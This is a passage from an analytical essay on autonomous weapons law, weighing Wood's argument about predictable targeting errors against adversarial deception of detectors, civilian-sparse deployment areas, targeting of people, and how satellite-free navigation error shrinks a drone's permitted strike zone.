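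Wood's example is an anti-tank weapon that sometimes mistakes heavy construction vehicles for tanks. Using it beside a building site might be unlawful, but it might be lawful if destroying the tanks is vital, no more discriminating weapon is available, and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. The commander has to make that judgement beforehand, on the information reasonably available at the time.

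The argument relies on the weapon's mistakes being predictable. Wood writes that a reliable system will also fail in fairly predictable ways, as when a bulldozer happens to match its target profile. An adversary can undermine this predictability with a pattern that makes the system classify an ordinary van as a tank. The commander may know that bulldozers are a risk and check that there are none nearby, but cannot make the same check for such a pattern.

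Limits on where and when a weapon can strike still help, because they restrict the damage without depending on the detector. A weapon confined to an area with three civilian vehicles can hit no more than three, even if its detector is completely deceived, whereas in a town it might find hundreds. Wood's position is therefore most persuasive for equipment in places with very few civilians. Amoroso and colleagues take a similar view. They accept purely defensive systems that shoot down missiles and object mainly to machines that choose human targets.

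The two sides differ more sharply over targeting people. Wood holds that machines can already match uniforms and recognise clear gestures of surrender, such as raised hands. Those abilities help little against soldiers in civilian clothes, and Wood distinguishes wars between uniformed armies from conflicts where fighters blend in with the population. The reports from Pokrovsk and Orikhiv suggest that one war can include both, so a commander can't rely on the type of conflict alone when deciding whether to let software choose which people to target.

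A geographic limit also works only if the drone has a reliable estimate of its position. After 50 km without satellite signals, its expected error is about 1 km by the rule of thumb used earlier. To be reasonably sure of staying inside its permitted area, it would have to treat the outermost 3 km as forbidden. That would reduce an area 10 km across to a usable 4 km and leave nothing of one 6 km across. The drone would then have to fix its position another way or turn back.
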